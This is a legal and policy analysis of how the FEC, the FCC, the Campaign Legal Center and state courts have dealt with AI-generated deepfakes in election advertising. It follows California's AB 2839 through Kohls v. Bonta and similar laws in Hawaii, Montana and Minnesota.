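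Cooksey said he voted as he did because the FEC lacked the authority and technical expertise, had too little experience with AI ads to write a general rule, and would probably violate the First Amendment if it banned deceptive AI ads. The agency had not yet considered any enforcement matter or advisory opinion involving AI. He added that doctored images were an old problem. In 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph that seemed to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former Communist leader, and Tydings lost his seat.

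His argument about authority was the strongest, because it rested on the statute's wording and the FEC's earlier decisions. He also inferred from the pending bills on AI ads that the FEC did not yet have the power they would grant. This inference adds little, since Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power or settle a doubt, and several of the bills would have gone far beyond § 30124, however broadly it is read.

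Public Citizen had asked for a rule that exempted ads with a clear disclosure, and CLC had endorsed that exemption. Cooksey's First Amendment argument therefore applies poorly to the petition. He expected a court to strike down a ban because disclosure would be a less restrictive alternative, but the proposed rule already allowed that alternative. A court might still have objected to the rule for other reasons.

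Cooksey's preference for deciding case by case is also hard to reconcile with his statement, which CLC had quoted, that people should know the limits before enforcement begins. He could have replied that the FEC should not punish anyone where the law is unclear. That is fair to candidates, but it gives voters no protection until someone tests the law.

Ellen Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, thought the agency could have issued a rule before the November election if it had moved faster. She accepted that the statute limited what the agency could do, but said it could have explained how to identify a fraudulent misrepresentation and what effect a disclaimer has.

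In its interpretive rule, the Federal Election Commission said only that the method used for fraudulent misrepresentation does not matter. A person can commit it with AI, a forged signature, a doctored document or a simple lie. The rule does not bind the public or the agency.

The last sentence of CLC's comment asked the FEC to clarify that using AI "to engage in fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority is unlawful", and the interpretive rule does nearly that. But CLC had wanted the clarification in a regulation that covered false depictions of what a rival says or does. The FEC did not decide whether a deepfake of a rival counts as misrepresentation and offered no safe harbour, so campaign lawyers had no more guidance about deepfakes in October 2024 than in August.

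Two Democratic commissioners saw the interpretive rule more favourably. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) said that it provided "the sought-after clarity" before the election, and presented it as a bipartisan compromise they had worked out with Dickerson and Trainor. They also called it a small part of what was needed and hoped Congress would pass the Senate committee's AI bills. In Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, co-president Robert Weissman had already accused the agency of preparing to "punt on a simple request".

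### An agency without a quorum

The FEC has been unable to follow the case-by-case approach since April 30, 2025, because it has too few commissioners to decide cases. It has six seats and needs at least four commissioners to act. Resignations and President Trump's dismissal of Weintraub left it with fewer than four, and by late 2025 only Broussard and Lindenbaum remained. Garrett (2025) explains for the Congressional Research Service that the FEC cannot issue rules or enforce campaign finance law without a quorum. The law stays in force, however, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases.

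Suing the FEC for delay does not solve this. When Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, sued in 2026 because the FEC had not acted on its complaint, the agency responded with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

On December 7, 2026, the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the FEC back to four members. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the agency had gone 19 months without a quorum, its longest such period, and had more than 300 enforcement matters waiting, roughly a third of them close to the five-year time limit for civil penalties. Even with the two nominees, progress on deepfakes would be difficult because the FEC needs four votes to adopt a rule or pursue a violation, so all two Democrats and two Republicans would have to agree.

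The FEC does not appear to have ruled on any AI ad since it issued the interpretive rule, including in the seven months before it lost its quorum. Some pending complaints may involve AI, but the FEC keeps them confidential. The time limit on a complaint about an ad from the 2026 midterms would not expire until 2031, but a penalty then would not help people who voted in 2026.

### The FCC and AI voices in phone calls

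The FCC moved faster, at least on phone calls. In February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, it ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. The ruling applies to calls from super PACs as well as candidates, whether or not the calls are deceptive.

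The FCC confirmed that an old statute covers a new technology, the kind of step CLC had wanted from the FEC. The FCC had an easier task because the statute already contained the word "artificial." The agency later imposed a $6 million fine over the New Hampshire calls under a separate rule against falsified caller ID.

### The proposal for on-air labels

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a labelling rule for political ads on radio and television, by a 3–2 party-line vote. It would have applied to ads from candidates and to issue ads from other groups, on broadcast stations and on programming that cable and satellite companies originate themselves. A station would have had three duties:

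1. It would ask the buyer of the ad whether it contained AI-generated content.
2. If the buyer said yes, it would make an announcement on air that the ad contained such content.
3. It would also record this in the online public file it keeps on political ads.

The proposal would not have banned any ad. This was consistent with broadcasting law, which forbids stations to censor candidates' ads. A station generally has to run a candidate's ad even if it suspects a deepfake, so a label may be the only warning it can give.

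CLC filed a comment in support on September 19, the day the FEC closed its own proceeding. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Supports FCC Regulation Requiring Disclosure of AI in Campaign Ads* (2024) says CLC urged the FCC to require on-air disclosure for any campaign ad "generated or modified" with AI. Potter had recommended a similar disclaimer to the Senate, but only for material that AI had created or *materially* altered.

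That difference matters because the FCC's definition of AI-generated content was very broad. It included images, audio and video made "using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depict a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event. The AAPC objected that almost every modern ad would qualify, so that a change to a candidate's hair colour would get the same label as a deepfake. It also objected that an honest ad made with AI would need a label, while a deceptive ad made without AI would not. Chilson had made a similar criticism of the Senate's first label bill, and it applies at least as well here. The FCC could have narrowed the definition in a final rule, and Public Citizen, which strongly supported the proposal, suggested refinements.

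Other opponents said the matter was outside the FCC's role. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2024), a free-speech group, argued that campaign communications belong to the FEC, which was "already considering the issue". FIRE's comment is dated September 19, the same day the FEC stopped considering it. The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, argued on September 4 that the FEC's authority over disclaimers did not prevent the FCC from adopting its own rule. The FCC described its proposal as a complement to the FEC's work. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, also supported the proposal.

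The supporters have the stronger argument about the FEC, because the two agencies have long shared this field and broadcast ads already carry disclosures under both sets of rules. It is harder to say whether Congress gave the FCC enough power. The Communications Act lets the FCC make stations identify an ad's sponsor, but it has no provision on how the sponsor produced the ad. The FCC would have had to rely partly on its general power to regulate stations in the public interest. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

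Even a lawful FCC rule would not have covered most of the deepfakes in CLC's examples. The Fauci images and the Vallas video spread on social media, and the Talarico ad was also online. The FCC does not regulate online ads, so a campaign could have run the same video with an announcement on television and without one on YouTube.

The FCC did not adopt the proposal before the change of administration. Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted against it, became chairman in January 2025, and the agency does not appear to have acted on it since.

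## State deepfake laws and CLC's defence of California's ban

CLC supported California's AB 2839, a ban on deceptive election deepfakes, while the legislature was considering it in 2024. In June 2025 it filed an amicus brief defending the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a First Amendment lawsuit by makers and fans of political satire. The judge agreed that deepfakes threaten elections, but he struck the law down that August because it suppressed too much protected speech. Federal judges have since ruled against similar laws in Hawaii and Montana. In August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, most of which allow deepfakes that carry a label.

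### AB 2839 and the Harris parody

Campaign Legal Center (CLC) wrote to the California Assembly's elections committee in April 2024 in support of AB 2839. CLC praised the bill for banning deceptive AI-made political communications and for giving victims a fast route to a court order, according to *CLC Testimony in Support of California AB 2839*, a summary of its comments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 17, 2024, and it took effect immediately.

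AB 2839 applied to "materially deceptive" audio and visual media, which meant media that someone had digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. In election communications, it banned two main kinds:

- Fakes of a candidate or elected official that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.
- Fakes of an election official, voting machine, ballot or voting site that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result falsely.

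S. 2770, the federal ban CLC had endorsed, does not include the second kind. It also exempts satire and parody outright, while California's AB 2839 exempted them only if they carried a notice that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Candidates also had to label deepfakes they published of themselves. Anyone who received banned material could sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

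The labelling rule for satire came late in the drafting. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by lawyers for the lead plaintiff, says legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace a full exemption for satire with this rule. CLC's letter predates the final text, and in court CLC said only that it had supported "versions" of the legislation.

The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, makes political videos as "Mr Reagan". He made the Harris parody that Elon Musk reposted in July 2024, a mock campaign ad in which the AI voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Musk's repost drew more than 100 million views. Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but Newsom said it should be illegal and promised a bill within weeks. Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839, and on October 2 Judge John Mendez blocked enforcement while the case continued. The satirical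 website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who reposts such material, later joined the suit.

### CLC's survey of state laws

CLC filed its brief on June 6, 2025, when both sides were asking Mendez to decide the case without a trial. The brief cites deepfake statutes in 23 other states (Campaign Legal Center, 2025). Most either ban knowingly distributing deceptive fakes or require a label. A few leave enforcement mainly to the people depicted, who can sue unless the material carries a disclaimer.

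| State | What the law covers | When it applies | Whom it covers | Effect of a label | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Realistic deepfakes made without consent and meant to injure a candidate or influence an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and during absentee voting | Anyone who knows the material is a deepfake or recklessly ignores the possibility | None | Criminal prosecution |
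| Michigan | False depictions meant to harm a candidate and change votes by deception, and likely to do both | 90 days before an election | Anyone who knows the depiction is false | Lifts the ban | Injunction, at the request of the attorney general, the person shown, an injured candidate or a group representing deceived voters |
| North Dakota | AI content in political communications that impersonates a human | No window in CLC's account | Anyone who communicates for a political purpose | The law requires one | None in CLC's account |
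| Washington | Deceptive synthetic media of a candidate in an "electioneering communication" | Depends on how the state defines that term | The sponsor | Gives the sponsor a defence | Injunction and damages, at the candidate's request |

Minnesota's law is the harshest of the four. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a disclaimer does not make a deceptive deepfake legal there. North Dakota's is the broadest in one respect, because it requires a label whether or not the content deceives anyone.

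CLC used the survey to argue that California's concerns were reasonable. It quoted *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, in which the Supreme Court said that a "broadly shared judgment is entitled to respect". So many statutes in so few years are decent evidence that legislators of both parties see a problem. But the survey also helped the plaintiffs, because California had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and CLC had described several less restrictive laws. In CLC's account, none of the four states in the table lets every recipient of a deepfake sue for damages, whereas California did.

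### The robocall and the gas stove signs

CLC's most prominent example of harm was the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, which reached thousands of voters. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind it, had paid $150 for the audio. CLC pointed out that New Hampshire then had no law against distributing a deepfake to the public, so prosecutors had to charge Kramer under older laws. A jury later acquitted him. In the summer of 2024, the state enacted two deepfake laws, one of which requires political ads to disclose deceptive AI.

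The robocall shows that a cheap fake can reach many voters and that older laws may fail to punish it. It is a weaker argument for a law as broad as AB 2839, because the call was meant to keep people from voting. A state could ban such attempts without regulating what people say about candidates' characters or policies.

The other example came from Indiana, where Mike Braun, then a senator, was running for governor in 2024. His campaign ran an ad showing his opponent at a podium while her supporters held up signs reading "NO GAS STOVES!" Someone had digitally added the slogan. A few months earlier, Indiana had begun requiring a disclaimer on "fabricated media" in campaign communications, and the ad had none. After reporters asked about it, the campaign replaced it with a labelled version and presented its compliance as a first for the state. CLC contrasted this with the Vallas deepfake in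 Chicago, where neither the city nor the state had a deepfake law.

Indiana's labelling law changed what voters saw during the campaign, without a court order. The press did most of the enforcing, which may not happen in a smaller race. The episode supports requiring labels, but Indiana law still allowed Braun's campaign to show voters a scene that never took place.

### CLC's constitutional argument

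California defended AB 2839 as a way to protect elections from fraud. CLC agreed and added that the law also serves voters' interest in making informed choices. It had long relied on this interest in disclosure cases, and it said the plaintiffs were ignoring it. CLC argued that a ban serves the interest because people can use campaign ads to judge candidates only if they can trust that the candidate they see is real. A label serves it more directly by telling viewers to be sceptical.

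As in its FEC filing, CLC had better precedents for requiring labels than for banning deepfakes. The Ninth Circuit decisions it cited on voters' interest in information concern disclosure. To defend the ban, it relied on *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which four justices recognized a compelling interest in protecting voters from "confusion and undue influence". *Burson* upheld a ban on campaigning near polling places, but people could still say the same things farther away. AB 2839, by contrast, would have kept the forbidden videos out of all election communications while it applied.

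CLC argued that the label requirement should face exacting scrutiny, not strict scrutiny. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld a San Francisco rule that would have required a group to give 35 percent of a printed ad to information about its sponsor and donors. CLC said that if California's label was too big, Mendez could read the law as limiting the label to a set share of the ad, as another federal judge in California had done with a donor disclaimer.

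CLC also told Mendez that no court had treated an informational disclaimer on election ads as unconstitutional compelled speech. But Mendez himself had found eight months earlier that AB 2839 probably compelled speech unlawfully. CLC could have answered that a notice on a joke differs from an ordinary campaign disclaimer, but then precedents about ordinary disclaimers would do little to justify the notice.

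Finally, CLC opposed the facial challenge, in which the plaintiffs asked Mendez to find the whole law invalid. It said AB 2839 had a "plainly legitimate sweep" and did not deserve the "strong medicine" of facial invalidation. It conceded that "aspects of the Act may benefit from further refinement", but the only one it identified was the size of the label. Satire and vagueness were two of the plaintiffs' main arguments, but CLC mentioned satire only in passing and did not respond to the claim that the law was vague.

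### Satire, vagueness and the ruling

The plaintiffs said AB 2839 would cover satire because people often mistake satire for the real thing. California replied that the law did not cover parody because parody does not purport to be authentic. The state had already weakened this answer by telling the court in 2024 that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. When Mendez asked in August 2025 whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position.

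That also helped the plaintiffs show that the law was vague. They asked how anyone could know in advance what was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please that candidate's supporters and offend everyone else.

Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs on August 29, 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted the first part of CLC's case, finding that deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the Biden robocall and the same passage of *Burson*. He did not discuss voters' interest in information as a separate justification or mention CLC's brief.

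He rejected nearly everything else CLC had argued. He wrote that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. Legislators who forbid only damaging fakes therefore risk a similar ruling, but if they also forbid flattering ones, they will face the AI Ads Act's problem of naming a victim.

California had compared AB 2839 to older rules on fraud and defamation. Mendez replied, as Cohn had argued, that fraud requires reliance and injury, while AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. He also worried that letting almost anyone sue invited malicious lawsuits.

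The law then failed strict scrutiny because Mendez thought California had less restrictive options. The state could have paid for public education about AI, or relied on defamation and privacy law, fact-checkers, and tools such as X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. It could also have limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, limited it to lies that actually interfere with voting, or let only the candidates who had been harmed sue.

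Some of these alternatives would work poorly in the last days of a campaign. A defamation suit can easily outlast the election, and California's expert said political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. But California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it had not. CLC's brief was little help because it called AB 2839 "proportionate" without comparing it with any less restrictive option.

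Mendez also disagreed with CLC about labels. He applied strict scrutiny and said the notice, which in many videos would have filled the screen, would drown out the plaintiffs' message. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". He cited a Ninth Circuit decision against a warning that took up 20 percent of an ad, but did not discuss CLC's precedent, *No on E*, where the same court had accepted a disclaimer that took up 35 percent. *No on E* was closer to the subject, since the other case concerned soft drink ads, though neither involved comedy.

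Mendez reasoned that a smaller label would not have saved the law either, because with the rest of AB 2839 gone, satirists would have had to label their work while people who meant to deceive voters would not. He also held that a law which discriminates by viewpoint is invalid on its face even if some of its applications would be lawful, which defeated CLC's argument about the law's "legitimate sweep". However, his injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from California's enforcement of AB 2839.

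### The separate law on platforms

Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on the same day, and Kohls challenged both. AB 2655 regulated large online platforms rather than the people who make and share deepfakes. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for the platform Rumble and other plaintiffs, describes the law's main duties. Platforms with at least a million California users had to let residents report deceptive election content, and then had 72 hours to remove or label whatever met the law's definitions.

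CLC did not discuss AB 2655 beyond a footnote saying that the two laws served similar interests. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, overrides AB 2655. He therefore did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, and the ruling does not affect laws aimed at the speakers.

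California appealed in September 2025, but only over AB 2655. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The plaintiffs have asked it to uphold the result on First Amendment grounds as well. A ruling on those grounds could weaken other deepfake laws in the nine western states the court covers.

### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Two of the 23 states on CLC's list have since lost in court. Hawaii's Act 191 banned distributing deceptive election ads in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on January 30, 2026, in another suit by The Babylon Bee. She objected that officials would have to judge the risk of harm by their own values, which could lead them to target particular viewpoints. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs, says Hawaii chose not to appeal.

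The ruling also casts doubt on CLC's fallback position. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, treats Act 191 as a disclaimer requirement. A state may not be able to save a vague ban just by exempting labelled material.

In Montana, a political committee sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction on September 16, 2026. As in California, the judge found a compelling interest but held that the law discriminated by viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer. The flyers resemble Braun's gas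 stove ad, the sort of manipulation CLC had offered as proof that such laws work.

Minnesota's law, which is harsher than any of these, is still in force. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, sued over it in September 2024. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the region refused to block the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court held Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief, 16 months after the law passed. X sued separately, and a judge dismissed its Section 230 claim in December 2025 for lack of standing, meaning X had not shown an injury that a federal court can address. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* notes that she did not rule on X's First Amendment claim. The ban has so far survived on procedural grounds and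 could still be struck down for the reasons Mendez gave.

CLC does not appear to have filed briefs in any of these later cases.

### State laws in late 2026

State legislatures have kept passing deepfake laws despite the rulings. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated in June 2026, lists new laws that year in Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont. In August, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 states with laws in effect and two more, California and Hawaii, whose laws judges had permanently blocked, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. CLC does not appear to keep its own count.

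Few states have banned deepfakes outright. Axios lists Minnesota, Texas and Maryland, and MultiState adds Oregon. The rest allow deepfakes with some form of disclosure. California and Hawaii have moved to laws that do not single out election deepfakes. California now requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general, and Hawaii has banned deepfakes in ads unless the person shown consents. A consent rule looks more like the older law on using someone's likeness, although a politician is unlikely to consent to satire.

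Congress could also override the state laws. Public Citizen opposes proposals from the Trump administration and some congressional Republicans that would cancel state AI laws without replacing them with meaningful federal protections. CLC did not address federal override in its brief, but such a law could undo more of the state regulation CLC has supported than all the court rulings so far.
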